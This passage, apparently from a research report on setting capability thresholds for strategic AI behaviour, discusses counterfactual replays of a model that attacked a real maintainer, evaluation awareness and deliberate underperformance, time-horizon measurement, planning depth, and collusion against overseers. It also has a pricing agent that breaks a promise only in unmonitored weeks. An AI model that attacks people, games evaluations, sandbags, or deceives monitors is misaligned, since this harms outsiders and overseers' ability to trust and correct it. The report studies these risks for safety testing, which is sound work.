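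Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. One possible explanation is that it sincerely but wrongly believed they weren't real. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing what the model had apparently learned before it attacked.

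On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary of Mythos 5's work up to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program generated realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

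After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it carried on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%).

| What the tester changes | What a change in conduct would indicate |
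|---|---|
| Which of two preferences the grader holds and which the leadership holds | The model follows one authority over the other |
| Evidence that the maintainer is real and uninvolved | The attack depended on a mistake about the target |
| An explicit instruction not to attack | The model obeys a stated limit |
| Whether the protected data is available without an attack | The attack was a means of getting the data |

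The results count against the honest-mistake explanation, although the edited summaries contained contradictory statements that may have confused the model. The model had also decided on the attack before each replay began. Replays from an earlier point might show whether the same facts would have stopped it from choosing the attack.

If the maintainer has nothing to do with the exercise, attacking them is less likely to produce the protected data. A model that was weighing consequences should therefore have attacked less as evidence of this accumulated. Mythos 5 did not, so its conduct fails the behavioural criterion on this fact, even though it was plainly dangerous. A developer whose threshold relied on this criterion alone could overlook a model that persists with a harmful plan whatever it learns. The last row of the table describes a better test of whether the attack served a purpose.

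The gap between answers and actions extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they had answered that an attack would harm real people. But the finding depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. With either question, a questionnaire would be a poor substitute for a behavioural test.

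The models' written reasoning was not much more helpful. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. In one, the model concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file.

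All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers see this as evidence for motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue.

### Lessons from ape language

A year before the replays, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the same institute, criticised much of the research in this area. It compared studies of AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting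 the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming. Much of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser for the model. Many studies also lack a control condition and report only that a model sometimes behaves imperfectly, as any system with some randomness in its output will.

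The critics also object to scenarios that lead the model towards the bad behaviour. In a well-known experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure, so it's hard to know what the result implies about ordinary use. Finally, the critics object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments do not establish. They compare a language model to an actor, whose behaviour when playing a gangster on stage does not predict how the actor behaves at home.

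The first complaint applies less to the two newer designs. Højmark and colleagues include striking transcripts, but they label them as cherry-picked and base their conclusions on rates from hundreds of samples. The replays began with a single incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues used it to compare several models quantitatively and built another evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios.

The mirrored documents are better controlled than the replays, because the two copies get similar material of equal length. The edits in the replays all supported the same conclusion, so if a model attacks less after 16 of them, the facts may have persuaded it, or a summary full of warnings may have made it more cautious in general. Edits of the same length about irrelevant details would help to separate these explanations.

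The complaint about leading prompts applies in part to both cases. The honesty documents described situations much like the later task, including ones where the grader rewards agents for secretly breaking rules. But the early checkpoint was given the same kind of documents and responded far less, so the documents alone cannot explain the late checkpoint's behaviour. In the AISI case, nobody designed the original task to tempt a model into attacking outsiders, so it is better evidence than an invented blackmail story. However, it was a hacking task with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

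UK AISI handled leading prompts differently in tests it reported in April 2026. In one set, models could sabotage AI safety research but were not prompted to, and none did. In the other set, sabotage was already under way and the model could continue it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. Reporting the two sets separately shows how much the result depends on how far testers push a model toward sabotage.

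Exact definitions partly answer the complaint about mentalistic language. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, "the model intended to move its rival" implies a prediction that a tester can check, even though it sounds like a claim about an inner life. "Reward-seeking" refers to a measured difference between two copies. "Motivated reasoning" is harder to justify, because the term suggests a cause while the evidence is a pattern of errors.

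Two other replies address the critique itself. A single well-documented case is poor evidence of how often a model does something, but it can show that the model is able to do it, which is what a capability threshold requires. The comparison with an actor has also been less reassuring since July 2026. Mythos 5 treated real people as characters in an exercise, and a model that mistakes a real situation for a fictional one can still hurt someone.

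Summerfield and colleagues' most useful suggestion may be to change the subject of a test scenario while keeping its structure. A model that wavers between conflicting instructions about shutting down may waver just as much when the instructions are about choosing a dessert. If it does, the test has measured how the model handles contradictory instructions, not whether it resists being switched off. Testers could add this control to almost any scenario with little extra work.

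### When the model suspects a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model can use this awareness to appear less capable or more cooperative than it is. Evaluation awareness is particularly damaging to counterfactual tests, because the tester changes one fact and relies on the model to treat both versions as real.

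Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. When it doesn't suspect one, it misbehaves in 40% of runs if misbehaviour would work and never if it wouldn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured effect shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4. The tester would then need about 190 runs of each version of the test, instead of about 15, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

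More runs do not help if one version looks more artificial than the other. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of unmonitored runs and 10% of monitored runs when it does not suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. The unusual lack of monitoring makes it suspicious in 80% of unmonitored runs, but it is suspicious in only 10% of monitored runs. The tester will observe misbehaviour in 8% of unmonitored runs (0.2 × 40%) and 9% of monitored runs (0.9 × 10%). The model therefore seems to behave slightly better without monitoring, although it behaves much worse without monitoring when it does not suspect a test.

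Models' awareness that they are being evaluated has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers found more covert harmful behaviour when they removed this awareness and less when they added it.

By autumn 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was limiting which models testers could study. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacking runs, but its written reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, and models that noticed this possibility generally did not attack. The researchers think this may explain part of the improvement over earlier Anthropic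 models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives only a lower bound on how often it is aware of one. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the subject, notes that Anthropic's Mythos has shown signs of awareness that did not appear in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. It detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

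Summerfield and colleagues question whether such results amount to awareness. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. But a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not know whether its own computer is indoors. The objection to the word "awareness" is fair, but if a model behaves differently when a scenario looks like a test, the results will be misleading whether or not the model is aware of anything.

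Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by replaying a real incident, but realism is hard to sustain. UK AISI placed an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Another approach is to change the model's belief by training it on documents instead of through the prompt, as Højmark and colleagues did. When they put the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 in one case treated it as a test and followed the user. Training on documents makes the manipulation less visible, but they are unsure that this will last, since a more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs.

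Testers with access to a model's internals can also use steering, altering its internal activity while it works. If they suppress the signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 5.5 and it still never attacks, better training is the more likely explanation. If the attacks return, their earlier absence depended on the model recognising the test. Steering can disturb other things too, so testers should compare it with an equally strong but irrelevant alteration. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access, which developers do not always give them.

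Until such methods are reliable, good behaviour by a suspicious model is weak evidence of safety. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even when the model believes its target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat an attack on such a target as important evidence of a failure, because some models also state that they are in a simulation during real use. This rule will produce some false alarms from models that would have behaved well had they known the target was real. Testers can estimate how many by correcting the model's mistaken belief and running the scenario again.

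## Planning horizon as a criterion

OpenAI's research categories include long-range autonomy, and the EU's code of practice mentions long-horizon planning. A developer could turn either into a threshold by using the length of task a model can complete, which testers already publish. A time horizon of 40 hours, for example, would be a more exact threshold than anything the policies now contain on strategic behaviour. But a model can complete very long tasks without considering what anyone else will do, and task length is only one of three quantities that people call a horizon.

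### Three meanings of horizon

Patience, the weight an agent gives to later payoffs, is distinct from time horizon (the length of task a system completes) and planning depth (the number of future steps it considers before acting). Economists express patience as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away.

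A system can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A coding agent that runs the tests, fixes the first error and runs the tests again may finish a job that would take a person a week, although it never looks past the next error. A chess engine looks many moves ahead but can't complete a software task. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues studied were patient, giving the next round's profit 95% of the weight of the current round's, but they chose prices by looking them up in a table, without working through any future rounds.

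Planning depth and patience are hard to tell apart from choices alone. Suppose an agent has three options.

| Option | Payoff at step 1 | Payoff at step 2 | Payoff at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 |

An agent that weights all steps equally will choose A if it considers one step, B if it considers two, and C if it considers three. But an agent that considers all three steps with a δ of 0.6 also chooses B, which is worth 5.4 to it, against 5 for A and 4.3 for C. The tester can distinguish this impatient agent from the two-step planner by raising C's payoff from 12 to 100. The impatient agent then switches to C, now worth 36, while the two-step planner stays with B because it never considers the third step. This works only if the agent has to think ahead to find the later payoffs, because a model that sees the whole table in its prompt can add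 up the rows.

### How METR measures time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure that most people now mean by "time horizon". The version METR used until autumn 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt.

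To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An expert familiar with the code might need much less. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

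The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. By the same formula, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on details of the method. The gap between the 50% horizon and the higher-reliability horizons matters for a threshold, because a model that deceives its overseers only half the time will probably not get many attempts.

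A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can consistently succeed at some tasks of that length and consistently fail at others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which use a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

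### Errors in a threshold set in hours

METR estimates uncertainty by resampling its task families, tasks and attempts many times and recalculating the horizon each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A tester could not have said whether the model was above or below a threshold of 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes about 13 months to grow from the lower end of that interval to the upper end.

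The figure also varies with reasonable choices of method. In a METR research note, excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well. Fitting other plausible curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

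A model's measured 50% horizon can fall when the model does better. In one experiment in METR's note, the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. A model that did strictly better could therefore have dropped below a 10-hour threshold. In the same note, a version with the same slope (β) for every model predicted held-out results better, so developers would benefit from using it.

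Equal multiples of time also do not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

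The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. This is a bigger problem for a capability threshold, which depends on a model's horizon, than for forecasts, which depend mainly on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours might then have a true horizon of 7 hours or 37.

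The tasks also no longer measure the strongest models reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By September it was testing Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based that judgment primarily on one task, training a small language model efficiently, and on information from Anthropic. Deciding whether models like these had crossed a threshold set in hours would have depended partly on information from their developer.

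The longer tasks added in November should help, but they don't settle how far the figures apply to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found no model-designed evaluation useful, although newer models had come much closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from a different index of ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but even a tenfold error would leave a large gap.

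### Endurance and skill without strategy

Even a perfect measurement of time horizon would not measure strategic behaviour. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The model has no rival whose payoffs a tester could change, so the results cannot show whether the model is other-responsive. Conversely, a person needs only a minute or two to solve the paired games with the actions U and D, so a model with a horizon of a few minutes might pass that test.

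"Endurance" only partly describes what the horizon measures. If a model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate would decline exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would then be nearly 4 hours, but it is actually 70 minutes. Its failures must therefore depend heavily on the kind of task as well as its length. GPT-5's results also suggest this, since they divide into tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved.

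*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the exponential and the METR-style curve on a set of mathematical programming problems and found that they ranked models in nearly the same way. It treats horizons as summaries of success on a particular benchmark, not as measurements of a mechanism. Two models with the same horizon may therefore have reached it by different means, one by planning carefully and the other by trying things quickly until something works.

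A long time horizon still affects how dangerous a model is, because some forms of sabotage would take weeks of work. But a short one offers limited reassurance, because a model that knows when to act can disable a monitor or insert a flaw into a program in a few minutes.

### Estimating planning depth

Planning depth is more closely related to strategy than task length is, because setting a trap requires thinking at least as far ahead as the opponent's reply. Researchers have estimated planning depth from an agent's choices and from a neural network's internal activity.

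*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used people's moves in a game to estimate how far ahead they plan. The first player to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares wins. The researchers wrote a program that scores a position by features such as how many pieces a player has in a row, then explores the most promising continuations and abandons poor ones. It also overlooks features at random, as a person might. They adjusted the program's settings to best predict each person's moves, then measured how far ahead the adjusted program looked. Better players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones.

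The estimate assumes that the program fairly describes how people think. A player who recognises a winning pattern at once may choose the same move as one who works it out five moves deep. The researchers therefore checked that the program also predicted how long people took over their moves and where they looked. Testers have no equivalent of eye-movement data for a language model. They can count the words it writes while reasoning, but the written reasoning may include steps the model didn't use and omit some that it did.

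In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, that proposes a move without a separate search through possible continuations. They replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time with its activity from a slightly different position. This did unusual damage when a future move in the best line would use that square, so the network was relying on information about moves not yet played. They then trained a simple probe to read the best move two turns ahead from the internal activity, and it was right 92% of the time in positions where the network identified a single best line.

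These results show that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. They don't establish how far ahead it can look, because the researchers chose positions in which look-ahead should be easy to find, and a probe that fails at five turns may be missing look-ahead that is there.

There is some evidence that language models do something similar over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku picked possible rhymes before writing the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the internal signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". An earlier study by Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, found little evidence that small models do computation only to help with later words, but more evidence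 that larger models do.

But planning a rhyme is very different from planning how to get past an auditor. Chess has fixed turns and a known board, so a researcher knows which square to examine for a move two turns away. An agent working on a company's computers has no fixed unit like a turn. A tester could count each word, each command or each day's work as a step, so the same plan could have a depth of 3 or 3,000. Modern models also do much of their planning in written reasoning, where a network with shallow internal look-ahead can build a deep plan one sentence at a time.

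A developer could avoid some of this by fixing the steps in advance. For example, testers could simulate a business with one decision per week and make the best first decision depend on whether the agent considers one, two or five weeks. They would then run the simulation with and without written reasoning, because a model might consider two weeks in one condition and five in the other. This test would be exact, but nobody has shown that its result would predict how far ahead the same model plans in other settings.

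### Patience in repeated games

An agent's planning horizon affects its strategy when agents meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other later. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

Now suppose they play without a fixed end, and the opponent follows a strategy of permanent punishment. It cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for ever. An agent with discount factor δ that always cooperates gets

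3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it defects, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

The discount factor δ that matters here includes the chance that the game continues. If an agent gives the next round 90% of the weight of the current one, and the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round, its effective δ is 0.45 and it should defect. A tester can therefore make a cooperating agent defect, without changing its patience, by telling it that the game will probably end soon.

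An agent that considers only the current round defects, because defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. An agent that considers two rounds and weights them equally cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round, for a total of 8 instead of the 6 it would get by defecting now. In the next round it makes the same calculation and postpones its defection again, so it keeps cooperating and defects only if it learns that a round is the last. Such an agent would produce Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections in Affonso's games, but a much deeper planner could produce them too.

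Overseers usually need time to notice misconduct. If the opponent takes k rounds to react, a defector collects 5 points in each of those rounds, and the condition for cooperation becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. With a delay of 7 rounds, δ must be at least 0.91, and with a delay of 30 it must be at least 0.98. An agent that weights all rounds equally would have to look k + 1 rounds ahead to see any punishment. A model that behaves well when checks come daily might therefore misbehave when they come monthly. Testers could vary the delay and record where the model's behaviour changes, which would give a joint measure of its patience and planning depth. Making the punishment harsher would help to separate the two, since a harsher punishment affects an impatient agent but not one that does not look far enough ahead to see it.

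With continuous actions, patience determines how much agents cooperate as well as whether they do. In the Cournot game with two firms, each would produce 30 units in equilibrium, and 22.5 if they maximised their combined profit. Suppose they agree to produce less than the equilibrium amount, and both return to it permanently if either breaks the agreement. They can then sustain 22.5 units each only if the discount factor δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. With a δ of 0.3, they can still limit output to about 25.9 units each. The same arithmetic applies to collusion between AI agents against the people overseeing them.

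Patience is harder to infer when an agent has several objectives. Suppose an agent can finish a job faster by breaking a promise, at a cost to its reputation later. If it keeps the promise, it may be patient, or it may be impatient but care a great deal about its reputation. To tell which, a tester would have to vary the delay while keeping the size of each benefit fixed.

Greater patience can make an agent safer or more dangerous. A patient agent has more reason to behave well while an overseer can still punish it, but it is also more willing to wait for a better opportunity to misbehave. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per round by behaving well for 50 rounds, after which it is trusted enough to take a prize of 100 points. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the losses are equivalent to about 10 points today and the prize to about half a point, so the agent won't pursue the prize. With a δ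 of 0.99, the losses are equivalent to about 39 points and the prize to about 61, so the long deception is worthwhile. A threshold on patience alone would not distinguish a reliable agent from one waiting to commit sabotage.

### Failures that appear only on long tasks

Long tasks can also reveal problems that short tests miss, even when a model's planning depth and patience are unknown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access to it.

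One cause was that this model often kept looking for a way to continue when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. Another was that OpenAI had designed many of its safeguards to judge one action at a time. In a long run, each action can look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is a memory failure and does not require strategy.

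Run length alone can make an unwanted action more likely. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of an unwanted action at each step, the chance of at least one is about 5% in a run of 50 steps and over 99% in a run of 5,000. In an evaluation made up of short runs, most runs would therefore show no unwanted action, even though nearly all of the model's long runs would contain at least one.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is encouraging, but the replays came from the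 incidents that had shaped the safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

Testers applying a capability threshold should run a model for about as long as its users will. A one-hour test does not measure what the model can do when it runs for a week.

### Regulating agents by the resources used to build them

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that testing will fail for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. They propose that governments should not permit developers to build these agents above a certain level of capability, and should control the resources needed to build them, such as computing power. The threshold would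 then depend on what went into a system rather than on how it behaved in a test.

They argue that because people who control an agent's reward can withhold it, a capable agent that plans for the long term could get more reward by making sure that nobody can interfere. A simple calculation supports this for a very patient agent that expects to succeed, but not for most others. Suppose an agent earns 3 points per step under human control, and would earn 5 per step for ever if it took control, or nothing if it failed. Suppose also that it must first spend 100 steps preparing, during which it earns nothing. Even with a 90% chance of success, the attempt gives a higher expected discounted reward only if the discount factor δ is above about 0.996.

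Another objection is that an agent trained by reward might not pursue reward. It might instead care about doing the task well, or have no stable goal. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues are some evidence against this objection, since o3's dependence on its beliefs about the grader grew during training. But their results for other models varied widely, and caring about a grader's opinion within one task falls far short of planning to secure rewards for years.

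The next premise is that nobody can test such an agent both safely and validly. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, but without one, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets one. The UK AISI incident illustrates the danger, and models' evaluation awareness illustrates the threat to validity.

The dilemma is less severe when testing capability than when testing propensity. To find out whether a model can evade a monitor, testers can instruct it to try in a closed environment, where success does no damage. The model doesn't need to believe the opportunity is real. Cohen and colleagues could answer that an agent with long-term goals would have a reason to fail such a test on purpose, and a tester who relies on scores alone can't convincingly rebut this. Evidence from the model's internals might help, but not yet reliably.

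OpenAI's experience suggests a middle course, in which a developer gives a model limited real access, watches it closely and stops the test when something goes wrong. OpenAI's test was more realistic than a simulation and less dangerous than a full release. This method works as long as the model's failures are visible and reversible. Cohen and colleagues' argument is about agents capable enough to hide their failures or keep developers from stopping the test, and success with weaker systems can't show that the method will work for such agents.

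The last premise, that resources are a usable guide to dangerous capability, is probably the weakest, because the relation between resources and ability changes. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a limit set exactly at the dangerous level will be eight times too high after three years. A regulator could lower the limit regularly, which would bring in more and more harmless systems, or set it far too low from the start. A record of computing power still has one great advantage over every test discussed so far, which is that a model cannot lower it by underperforming.

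A regulator also cannot tell from computing power whether a system plans. Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the rule to long-term planning agents, but somebody still has to decide which systems those are. A program trained from the beginning to maximise reward over years would clearly qualify, and one that only predicts the next word would not. Today's leading models fall in between, since developers first train them to predict text and then reward them for completing tasks of increasing length. A regulator could base the decision on the training records, for instance on the length of the longest task the developer rewarded. That would be easy to check, but a model rewarded only for day-long tasks could still learn to plan for a month.

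## Comparing the criteria and writing a trigger from them

None of the three families of criteria meets all five requirements for a trigger, but they fail different ones. A developer can therefore combine the exact scoring of the game-theoretic tests with the realistic settings of the behavioural tests, and use planning horizon to decide how long the tests should run.

| Requirement | Game-theoretic | Behavioural | Planning-horizon |
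|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Weak: nobody has shown that models that do well in games also get past monitors | Strong: the scenario can include a monitor | Partial: some sabotage takes weeks, but a model can disable a monitor in minutes |
| Score rises with danger | Partial: the share of paired games solved rises with skill at prediction, but exploitability and distance from equilibrium can mislead | Partial: a model that attacks whatever the consequences shows no effect | Partial: a 50% time horizon can fall when a model improves |
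| Known error | Strong: testers can check the scoring on programs whose rules they wrote | Partial: researchers have checked one method on models with known motives, but a null result is hard to interpret | Partial: intervals exist but are wide (5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Resistance to underperformance | Weak: the losing move is usually obvious | Weak: models recognise many scenarios as tests | Weak: a model can fail a long task on purpose |
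| Rule fixed in advance | Strong: the developer can fix the method of generating games and the cut-off | Partial: testers must replace scenarios that models have learned to recognise | Strong, if the developer also fixes the tasks and the fitted curve |

Adding these ratings up would be a mistake, because a test cannot serve as a trigger if its score has no connection to danger, however accurate the test is. This rules out using ordinary games on their own. All three families of test are also weak against deliberate underperformance, so combining them does not solve that problem.

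### A pricing agent with three objectives

Suppose an AI agent sets the weekly price of a kettle for a retailer that wants profit, market share and satisfied customers. The retailer has one main rival, and each kettle costs either shop $15. If the agent charges p₁ and the rival charges p₂, the agent's shop sells 60 − 2p₁ + p₂ kettles a week and the rival sells 60 − 2p₂ + p₁. Each sets its price on Monday without seeing the other's.

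A game-theoretic test would measure how the agent's price responds to the rival's costs. If profit is the agent's only objective, its best response is $22.50 plus a quarter of the rival's price, and in equilibrium both shops charge $30. The tester then raises the rival's cost per kettle to $27. This doesn't change how the agent's results on the three objectives depend on the two prices. If the agent expects the rival to raise its price to $36, the rival's best response to $30, it will charge $31.50. An agent that ignores the rival's incentives will stay at $30. If the agent's price varies between runs with a standard deviation of $1, about eight runs at each cost give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

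This test can still work if the agent also pursues either of the other two objectives. Suppose the agent treats every extra sale as worth $6 because the sale increases its market share. It then prices as if a kettle cost $9, which lowers its price by $3 whatever the rival charges. But it still raises its price by $1.50 when it expects the rival to go from $30 to $36. The same is true if it places a constant value on each dollar it saves its customers.

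A behavioural test would add a rule and a monitor. Suppose the retailer has promised customers never to charge more than $25, and a compliance program checks prices in some weeks but not others. The agent can find the schedule in the company's files. If the rival charges $30, breaking the promise raises weekly profit from $400 to $450. The tester compares how often the agent breaks the promise in checked and unchecked weeks. If it did so in 40% of unchecked weeks and 5% of checked ones, the behaviour would count as strategic, provided that an irrelevant change moved the rate by only one or two percentage points.

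A planning test would measure how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a launch discount costs $100 a week for five weeks and then brings in an extra $300 a week for another five. The discount looks profitable only to an agent that considers at least seven weeks, since the first five lose $500 and the next two bring in $600. An agent that considers all ten weeks will still refuse the discount if its weekly discount factor is below about 0.80. The agent's time horizon, by contrast, would show only how long a retail task it can finish.

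The tests disagree about most of the agents a retailer might use.

| Agent | Responds to the rival's incentives | Adapts to the compliance checks | Looks at least seven weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges $30 | No | No | No |
| Best-responds to the rival each week and keeps the promise | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps the promise and plans a season from its own sales records | No | No | Yes |
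| Charges $25 in checked weeks and $30 in the others | No | Yes | No |
| Does all three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A trigger that required all three results would catch only the last agent and miss the fourth, which deceives its employer with a very simple pricing rule. A trigger that required any one result would also flag the second and third agents, which are doing what the retailer bought them to do. The compliance-check column is the one that matters for oversight.

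The agent that always charges $30 breaks the promise every week, and none of the tests flags it. Like Mythos 5 in the replays, it continues its conduct whatever the circumstances. An ordinary monitor would catch this agent in the first checked week, but a developer still needs a separate rule for harmful conduct that isn't strategic.

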